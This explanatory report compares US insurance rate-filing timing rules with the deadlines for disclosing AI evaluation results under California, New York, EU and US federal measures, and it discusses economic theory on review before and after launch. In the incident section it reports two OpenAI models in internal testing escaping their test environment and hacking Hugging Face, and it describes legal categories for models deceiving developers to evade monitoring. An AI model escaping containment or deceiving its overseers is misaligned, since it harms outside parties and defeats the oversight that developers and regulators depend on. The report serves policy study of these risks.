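# When Regulators Should See AI Evaluation Results: Lessons from Insurance Rate Filing

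## How insurance filing rules work and how they map onto AI evaluations

Rate filing is the system through which US insurers tell state regulators what prices they will charge and why. Each state sets its own timing. Some make an insurer wait for approval, some let it charge the new price as soon as it files, and some let it charge first and file later. Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and governments now face a similar choice about whether a reviewer should see the results before a model's release, at release or afterwards. The states have used all three timings for decades, and economists have measured what followed. That record is relevant to deciding when regulators should see AI test results and to weighing the drawbacks of each option.

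### Why states review insurance prices

Insurers have to price a policy before they know what it will cost them, because it covers accidents that have yet to happen and some claims take years to settle. Before 1944, American insurers coped by pooling their claims data and setting prices together, openly and legally. *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets* (Tennyson, 2007) traces rate regulation to the fear that insurers who pooled information might charge monopoly prices, and the fear that those who did not might undercut one another until some failed. In 1944 the Supreme Court brought the industry under federal antitrust law. The next year Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shielded insurers from that law so long as the states regulated them, and by 1948 every state had a rate law.

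Both fears survive in the usual legal standard: rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate, publishes a manual on the subject. According to NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), regulators generally call a rate excessive if it brings in more than the insurer needs for an acceptable profit, and inadequate if the insurer could not keep charging it for long without threatening its solvency. Unfair discrimination is a price difference that expected costs cannot reasonably explain. An insurer that charges men and women different prices discriminates, but it does so unfairly only if their expected costs give no reason for the gap. (A few states restrict the use of gender in car insurance anyway.)

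In a filing, the insurer argues that its price meets the standard. It starts with past premiums and claims, then adjusts them for earlier price changes, inflation, claims that customers have not yet reported and average yearly catastrophe losses. It adds expenses and a profit margin. Much of the argument depends on the loss ratio, which is claims paid or owed divided by premiums. Suppose an insurer can cover its expenses and profit with a loss ratio of 65 percent, but projects 70.2 percent at its current prices. Dividing the projected ratio by the target gives 1.08, which supports a price increase of 8 percent.

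A higher loss ratio means cheaper insurance relative to claims. Economists often treat the inverse of the ratio as the unit price of insurance. At a loss ratio of 65 percent, customers pay about $1.54 for each dollar of claims.

The state's reviewer checks that the filing is complete, compares it with the law, and writes to the insurer about anything missing or doubtful. NAIC warns that waiting for these letters can account for much of the time a filing takes. It also acknowledges that regulators sometimes cannot examine insurers' catastrophe models in detail, and that prediction methods are changing faster than many states' tools for checking them. Anyone who reviews AI test results will face the same problems immediately. Each state's confidentiality law determines whether the public can see the filing.

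### One price increase under five rules

Suppose the same 8 percent increase is for home insurance and the insurer has it ready on day 0. Customers would pay it as they buy or renew their policies.

Under **prior approval**, the insurer may not use a rate until the regulator approves it or a set period runs out. In Washington State, the insurance commissioner sees the filing on day 0 and has 30 days to disapprove it. The state code allows 15 more days if the commissioner gives notice. No customer pays an increase that the commissioner disapproves in time. If the commissioner does not respond, the increase takes effect after day 30, or day 45 at the latest.

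California's version can take far longer. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, a filing normally counts as approved 60 days after public notice. But the commissioner must hold a hearing on a personal insurance increase above 7 percent, such as one of 8 percent, if a consumer requests it in time. The outer limit is 180 days, though hearings and lawsuits can extend it. The insurer must prove that the increase is justified.

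Under **file and use**, the insurer must file a rate on or before the day it starts using it, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Property and Casualty Rate Reviews* describes Texas, "like most other states," as a file-and-use state. The Texas Insurance Code's *Rate Filings and Supporting Information* (2026) allows an insurer to charge a rate from the day it files. So customers can start paying the 8 percent increase on day 0, the same day the regulator sees it.

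Objecting to a rate is then slow. The Texas Insurance Code's *Commissioner Action Concerning Rate Filing Not Yet in Effect; Hearing and Analysis* (2026) gives the commissioner until the rate takes effect or until day 30, whichever comes first, to disapprove it in advance. An insurer that uses its rate immediately leaves almost no time for that. Once customers are paying, the Code's *Commissioner Disapproval of Rate in Effect; Hearing* requires a hearing on at least 20 days' notice, and the commissioner cannot bar the rate until at least 45 days after the hearing closes. If the whole hearing took place 20 days after notice, the insurer could keep charging the increase until 65 days after notice. In most file-and-use states, a late disapproval affects only future charges, according to NAIC, though some states can require refunds.

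Under **use and file**, an insurer can start charging a new rate before filing it. Florida offers this as an option, and Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025) requires the insurer to file within 30 days after the rate takes effect. Customers may therefore pay the new rate for up to 30 days before the regulator sees it. If the regulator then finds the rate excessive, it must order the insurer to return the unjustified part to each policyholder.

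Under **flex rating**, the procedure depends on the size of the rate change. An insurer needs no approval for a change within a set band, but usually needs it for a larger one. The General Statutes of Connecticut's *Rate filing re personal risk insurance* (2026) lets a rate take effect on the day of filing if it changes prices by no more than 6 percent statewide and raises them by no more than 15 percent in any one territory. The 8 percent increase falls outside that band but would fall within the 12 percent band in NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Flex-Rating Regulatory Improvement Model Act* (2026), a template from an association of state legislators who want states to use it as a step towards lighter regulation. Any such limit gives an insurer a reason to request a change just below it, even when its own figures support a larger one.

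A rate increase above the threshold does not always need prior approval. In Connecticut it falls under file and use, with a 30-day wait if the market is not competitive, according to NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart of every state's rules.

The last system is **open competition**, under which rates need no approval and often no filing. Customers pay the increase on day 0, and the regulator may first hear of it from a complaint. The insurer must still keep its supporting data and hand it over on request. Wyoming uses this system for most property and casualty insurance, but it requires prior approval again if the commissioner finds that a market is not competitive. In a drafting note to its *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), NCOIL, the legislators' association, invites states to consider ending rate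 filing for every competitive line.

The NAIC chart shows that most states apply different filing rules to different products, with stricter rules for workers' compensation and lighter rules, or none, for large commercial buyers. Tennyson counted 21 states that actively regulated car insurance rates in 2006 and 18 that did so for home insurance, but only 7 that did so for most other commercial policies.

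### Three clocks

The labels can also mislead. Under the "file and use" procedure in Florida's statute, the insurer must file at least 90 days ahead and may not charge the rate while the regulator reviews it. If the regulator doesn't answer within 90 days, the rate counts as approved. This is effectively prior approval, but Tennyson notes that analysts generally class filing-based systems as competitive. A study that sorted states by label could therefore group Florida, with its 90-day wait, with Texas, where insurers can use a rate the day they file it.

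It helps to distinguish three clocks in a filing rule. The arrival clock sets when information must reach the reviewer. The answer clock sets when the reviewer must respond, if at all. The action clock sets when the reviewer may intervene and whether a remedy can apply to money that customers have already paid.

Legislators can decide separately when insurers must file, whether they need approval, and how far back a remedy reaches. Under Georgia's file-and-use law, insurers file most property and casualty rates 45 days before using them, without needing approval. Under Florida's use-and-file option, insurers file after they start using a rate, and the remedy reaches back to the first payment. Both combinations have uses for AI, but they are easy to miss if the debate is only about whether review should come before or after launch.

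The deemer clause connects the answer clock to the action clock by treating a filing as approved if the regulator has not acted by a deadline. In the NAIC chart, the deadlines range from 15 days for title insurance in Maryland to 90 days for medical malpractice insurance in West Virginia. Health insurance deadlines are typically 30 or 60 days, according to the *Insurance Rate Review Study* from the Petris Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

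The pressure a deadline puts on a reviewer depends on what pauses the clock. Florida's 90 days keep running while the regulator waits for the insurer to answer questions, so a reviewer with an incomplete file and a week left must either disapprove the rate on weak grounds or let it through. California pauses its 180-day clock during a lawsuit that the insurer or an intervenor has brought over the filing.

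States also differ in how much protection a rate has after it is approved by silence. The Florida Statutes let the regulator review any rate at any time, but for a year after an approved rate takes effect, the regulator may not disapprove it as excessive unless the filing contained a material error or misrepresentation. This protection also covers rates approved by silence. During that year, a rate that nobody read can therefore be safer from challenge than one the insurer used before filing.

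Without such a deadline, or with a very long one, review can become a bottleneck, in which the queue rather than the product's readiness sets the launch date. In *The Price of Over-Regulation*, a study for the C.D. Howe Institute in Canada, Caracciolo (2025) argues that prior approval decisions take several months in many markets, and that insurers who cannot raise prices in time may stop selling. Caracciolo favours flexible pricing, but concedes that file and use leaves regulators less time to check whether a price is appropriate. With a short deadline and too few staff, review can become a rubber stamp, in which regulators approve nearly every filing without changes. Finding out how often either problem occurs requires records of actual filings, not just the statutes.

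### Evaluations, system cards and the meaning of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the most advanced of its time. Its developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. One kind measures how much a model helps novices with work relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic ran such trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and also scored it on an open-source biology benchmark.

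*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published rules for such testing. Nine define capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need stronger protection. Nine also say when or how often they will test, typically during training and before and after deployment.

Developers commonly publish a model's evaluation results and describe its safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. A system card is the closest thing AI has to a rate filing, but developers mostly compare their results with thresholds they chose themselves, while insurers must satisfy a test that legislators wrote. Laws have begun to impose duties on AI developers as well.

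The filing rules translate as follows.

| Insurance rule | AI counterpart | Reviewer's power before release |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer submits evaluation results and holds the model back until the reviewer approves or a deadline passes | Can block or delay the model |
| File and use | The developer submits results by release day, or a fixed time before it, and needs no approval | Can read results that arrive early and raise concerns |
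| Use and file | The developer releases the model and submits results within a set period | None |
| Flex rating | The developer releases small updates on notice, but large changes need approval | Can block large changes only |
| Open competition | The developer keeps its test records and submits them only on request | None, unless the reviewer asks for records |

Of the filing rules in the table, flex rating would be the hardest to apply to AI. Insurers and regulators can agree on the percentage by which a price has changed, but there is no comparable unit for a change in an AI model. The obvious substitute is to require approval only when an update crosses a capability threshold, but the reviewer would then depend on the developer's own tests to know whether approval was required.

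AI also lacks a natural date from which to count a filing deadline. An insurance rate has no effect until a customer pays it, but a model can have effects well before its public release. Developers often begin with internal deployment, using the model inside their own company, and may then give access to selected partners. Suppose a developer's staff start using a model on day 0, partners get it on day 40, and the public gets it on day 90. A rule requiring results 30 days before "release" would set the deadline at day 60 if release means the public launch, day 10 if it includes partner access, and 30 days before day 0 if it includes internal deployment.

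The event that should trigger a filing of evaluation results depends on the danger. Public release matters most when the worry is misuse by outsiders, but it comes too late for a model that could cause harm inside the company or be stolen from it. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, makes a similar distinction. It requires safeguards before deployment for capabilities rated "High," and during development as well for those rated "Critical," whether or not the company plans to release the model. A government rule that counted its filing deadline from public launch would miss the stage at which OpenAI thinks its most dangerous models first need safeguards.

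### What researchers measure

The insurance evidence on timing covers four outcomes: prices, availability, new products and queues. Of these, prices best show whether review does what legislators wanted, since one of its main purposes is to prevent excessive rates. Researchers measure prices using premiums or the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums). The loss ratio can mislead, because a bad storm season raises claims and makes insurance look cheaper even if no insurer has cut its prices.

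Availability matters because a low price doesn't help people who can't get insurance at that price. When regulators hold rates below expected costs, insurers tend to turn away the riskiest customers, who end up in the residual market, an insurer of last resort or assigned pool. Tennyson found a residual market for car insurance in every state and one for home insurance in 33. Rates in these markets are subsidised, and the rest of the market helps to cover their losses. A growing residual market can therefore be a sign that regulators have kept prices down by shifting some of the cost onto the rest of the market. The equivalent in AI would be a developer withholding a model from a country or delaying its release there.

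Researchers look at whether insurers introduce fewer new products, or introduce them later, where they must wait for permission. Queues are the simplest outcome to define, as the number of days between a filing and a decision. But that number means little without knowing how often the reviewer changed anything.

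## What current AI rules require, and when

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to disclose their test results by launch day, but none makes them wait for approval. In insurance terms, these laws come closest to "file and use". The US federal government has sought access to models before launch, but only from developers who volunteer it.

Rules differ on what counts as a launch. This matters in the earlier example, where a developer's staff start using a new model on day 0, selected partners get it on day 40, and the public gets it on day 90.

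### Which developers the rules cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

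The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that computing power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives the developer extra duties. The Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with it. Most of the reporting deadlines are in the Code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

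The independent experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and they wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Without the extra staff, review could gradually become a formality.

### Test results on launch day

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be brief, covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance that the model will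 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

The developer doesn't have to send this report to any agency. State officials can read it on the website at the same time as the public. New York's rule is the same on this point. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, found that the two states require identical transparency reports.

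In both states, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In the example, the report is therefore due by day 40 if the partners use the model in their work, but not until day 90 if they only test it. A developer could delay its report by 50 days by describing its early customers as testers.

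The EU's Code requires developers to disclose much more, and to disclose it to a regulator. By the time a developer places a model on the market, it must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must include every evaluation result that helps to explain the model's systemic risks, along with how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is the nearest thing in AI to the supporting data in a rate filing. Samples let a reviewer begin to judge whether a test was any good, rather than only check from a summary whether the developer did it.

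In California and New York, a developer may redact its published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Code, by contrast, allows redactions in the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require them.

However, the Code lets a developer send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer judged the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include the most useful part, the evaluation results and the outside evaluators' reports. For a model that reached the market on day 90, those could arrive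 as late as day 111 if no public holidays intervened. During those three weeks, the AI Office would have the developer's conclusions without the evidence for them, and the rule would work like use and file.

### Updates and changes to the developer's own standards

Developers often release modified versions of their models, so a reporting rule has to specify which changes are large enough to require a report. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides whether a change is substantial. RAISE does the same. This resembles flex rating, except that an insurer in Connecticut cannot choose its own percentage band.

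The Code gives developers more direction. They must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as new training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market. But the AI Office need only receive the update within five business days of the developer confirming it, and the 15-day extension is also available here, so the regulator may not see the assessment until after release.

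For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model is comparably safe to one the developer has already assessed.

Timing also matters for safety frameworks, because they contain the thresholds that developers compare their results against. California and New York require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This is a use-and-file rule with the same period as Florida's option for insurance rates. As the laws are written, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser version a week later, and publish the new framework up to three weeks after that. The transparency report would have to summarise the assessment, but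 readers could not compare it with the current framework. The Code largely prevents this by requiring developers to have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before they place the model on the market.

### Information that arrives before launch

The United States briefly required early reporting. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

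Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order takes a voluntary approach, and the relevant part, section 3, has three elements.

The order first requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Because the process is classified, developers may not know the threshold. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers where appropriate, and lets developers ask about a model that is still under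 development.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government use a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give the government only one day and still be within the period. The period is counted back from the planned release to partners, regardless of the public launch date. In the example, government access could begin no earlier than day 10 and would end when the partners got the model on day 40. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the framework would let it help choose the rest. If a developer launched publicly without a partner stage, no period in the order would plainly apply.

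The third element is a provision that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. This limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

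A draft of the order from May, which the White House rejected, would have allowed 90 days. The administration has not published the finished framework, and The Information reported in November 2026 that officials were refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the agencies usually take, what they do with a worrying result, or whether a developer faces consequences for ignoring their advice.

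An insurance rate filing contains the insurer's own calculations, and SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's own tests. Section 3 instead gives officials the model, so they can run tests themselves. They therefore depend less on the developer's honesty and skill, but they must finish testing within a month and can test only the models that developers choose to hand over.

New York also requires a filing before launch, but it doesn't include test results. A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes owners.

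These statements go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, whose superintendent will oversee both these and insurance rate filings. RAISE does not include a step for the office to approve statements, but it lets the office decide what information the form must contain and consider further reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers submit their safety frameworks. New York could therefore ask for more information, and perhaps earlier, without a new statute. Developers pay the office's costs, which gives it a way to fund more reviewers if the workload grows.

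### Models in use inside the company

SB 53 has a separate reporting schedule for models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

A quarterly schedule is not tied to the day a model goes into internal use. In the example, if a summary had gone out just before day 0, the next would be due at about day 90, when the model was reaching the public. The developer may also choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the state in writing. New York's version is slightly stronger because its office must agree to any other schedule. In both states the duty covers "any assessment," so how much officials learn depends on how much assessing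 the developer has done. But the laws require each large developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The EU's Code expects developers to assess models throughout development, starting with lighter tests at stages the developer defines. But the full assessment and the Model Report are tied to the date the model goes on the market, so the developer may know a great deal about a model months before the AI Office receives the report.

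### When something goes wrong

Incident reports have separate deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it knows enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it hard to extend the deadline by delaying that determination.

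Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must make an initial report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

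Fast reporting matters little if the law's definition of an incident leaves out what happened. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack did not trigger California's law and that OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to models in training and evaluation.

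SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. It covers four kinds of incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third requires harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law defines. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. A break-in at another company that injured nobody and did no more than $1 billion in damage could count only under the fourth, if at all. RAISE copies the definition, so New York's 72-hour deadline would probably not have helped. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and applies to incidents throughout a model's life,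 so a developer would probably have had to report a hack like OpenAI's within five days.

### Who can delay or stop a release

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to hold back a model and sets no deadline for a reply. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large. New York sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement.

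These penalties do make a developer's promises enforceable. But the developer wrote the promises, and one that promised little would have little to break.

The AI Office has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's published answers to developers, it can request information, get access to a model to run its own evaluations, require safeguards, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU recently postponed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

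The Commission has told developers that it prefers to use "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases these dialogues do not settle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that even then, the AI Office may open another structured dialogue before it demands changes. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

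The AI Office is in a similar position to an insurance commissioner in Texas, who can act against a rate after customers have started paying it, but only through a slower process. The AI Office has one advantage, which is that the Code has no deemer clause. If the AI Office doesn't respond to a report, that doesn't count as approval, and the developer gets none of the protection that Florida gives an insurer whose rate took effect because the regulator didn't respond. The lack of a deemer clause also means that a developer cannot be sure when, or whether, the AI Office has finished with its report.

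A regulator that receives the main evidence on launch day, or three weeks later, will seldom know enough to restrict a model before launch, even if it could in principle do so, unless the informal dialogues have already revealed a problem.

### Audits and pending legislation

The newest American commitments are in an accord that the White House announced on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

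The commitments had no dates until December. By December 31, 2026, each company is now to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By the same date, each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then launch several models before the auditor reports on any of them. None of the dated commitments requires the company to send the auditor's findings to the government.

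WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two California laws from the 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

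Congress could override much of this. In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development. If the bill became law, its effect on when developers must disclose would depend on whether its disclosure dates matched those in the laws it displaced.

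### The rules compared

The table sorts the current rules by the three clocks. The answer clock has the fewest entries, and none of these rules sets a deadline for a reviewer to respond to a developer's test results.

| Rule | What the developer discloses, and to whom | Arrival clock | Answer clock | Action clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, launch report | Summary of risk assessments and results, to the public | By deployment to a third party | None | Fines afterwards; no power to delay release |
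| SB 53, internal use | Summary of any risk assessments, confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None | Fines afterwards; no power to stop use |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same launch report and internal-use summaries, the latter to the Department of Financial Services; also a company disclosure statement | Statement before the developer operates in New York; other dates as in California | None | Fines afterwards; no approval step, but no operating without a statement |
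| EU AI Act and Code | Full evaluation results and samples, to the AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None | Can require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model itself, to federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None in the order; framework unpublished | No licensing power under section 3 |
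| White House Accord | No test results to government; companies hire external auditors | Hiring by December 31, 2026; no date for findings | None | None; commitments are voluntary |

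## What theory predicts about review before and after launch

Most current AI rules let officials act only after a model is released, if at all. Economists have long debated when that is enough, usually by comparing safety regulation, which requires precautions before anyone is hurt, with liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards.

### Who knows, who can pay and who will sue

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

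Liability usually makes better use of what is known about a product's risks, because a company generally understands its own product better than an official does and has a reason to use that knowledge if it expects to pay for any harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) models a regulator who cannot tell companies apart and so has to set one standard to suit the average risk. The safest companies then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. The regulator does better if it knows something that companies don't. In AI, a security agency might know what foreign hackers are attempting, or a reviewer might notice the same flaw in several developers' test results.

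Liability deters less when the injurer cannot pay in full or victims are unlikely to sue. In Shavell's model, a company weighs the cost of precautions against what it expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion in assets could cause $60 billion of harm, and there is a 50 percent chance that victims would sue. The developer would expect to pay $10 billion after an accident, so it would take only the precautions that a harm one-sixth as large would justify.

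Insurance doesn't fully close this gap. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) considers someone who could cause $100,000 of harm but would have to pay only $30,000 of it without insurance. Seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would go towards damages this person would never have paid, so buying less coverage, or none, can be rational. This matters for AI because liability operates in practice largely through insurers, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out.

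Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if each loses only a little. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never learn which model wrote it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a similar argument that liability will often be inadequate in high-stakes settings where violations are hard to detect.

Administrative cost, however, favors waiting until after launch. Courts deal only with cases in which someone alleges harm, while a pre-launch reviewer must also process filings for products that would never have hurt anyone.

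Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability when companies are unlikely enough to be sued, have few enough assets, or pose similar enough risks. Using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies beyond it. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) reports no consensus among legal scholars that acting afterwards is generally more efficient.

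Even within one insurance rate filing, the best time for review can depend on the type of error. Review after a rate takes effect works much better for rates that are too high than for rates so low that the insurer fails. An insurer that overcharges knows whom it overcharged and can usually repay them, but if an insurer fails, there may be nobody left to pay claims.

### Waiting to learn

Shavell's comparison offers less guidance when nobody yet knows whether a product is harmful. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator who can discover a project's true effect only by letting it go ahead. When the company wants to proceed, the regulator should block the project in advance only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

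Suppose a product has equal odds of bringing $8 billion of benefit in each of two years or $10 billion of harm in each. On average it loses $1 billion a year, which would be a good reason to block it if approval were permanent. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful product after the first year, the second year brings an average gain of $4 billion before the cost of withdrawal. The regulator withdraws the product half the time, so its average value over both years is $3 billion minus half the cost of withdrawal. Allowing it makes sense if withdrawal costs less than $6 billion.

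Companies can deliberately make a decision harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a breakup harder when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's. An AI developer could go further by publishing a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. The threat of reversal can also deter projects that would probably have done good, so a regulator may sometimes do better by promising not to reopen a decision. Florida makes a limited promise of this kind by protecting approved insurance rates for a year.

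Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology, such as AI, spreading through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

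**extra output now > current disaster risk × chance of being stuck × value lost by being stuck**

In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology then has a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop using it, at a cost of one to five times the sector's gross output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8 percent. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent a year.

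In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes a short delay matter less compared with the long-run gains. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small relative to output, so faster improvement justifies faster adoption there. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they put into the model, so the 40 and 60 years are not recommendations for a pause.

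The result also depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that some harms appear only through real use. Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of also causing $4 billion of damage in each. Using it for one period loses $200 million on average. If that period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can stop using it if it is, the second period adds a 70 percent chance of gaining $1 billion. Trying the technology is then worth $500 million on average, ignoring discounting.

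Even in Gans's model, caution can make sense when adoption is irreversible. An optimistic regulator should then adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial. Laboratory tests detect a product's direct effects better than the effects of millions of people changing their behaviour in response to it. Before an AI model launches, a reviewer is therefore more likely to learn whether it can help someone build a weapon than whether it will leave students less motivated.

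### A break-even rule for holding a launch

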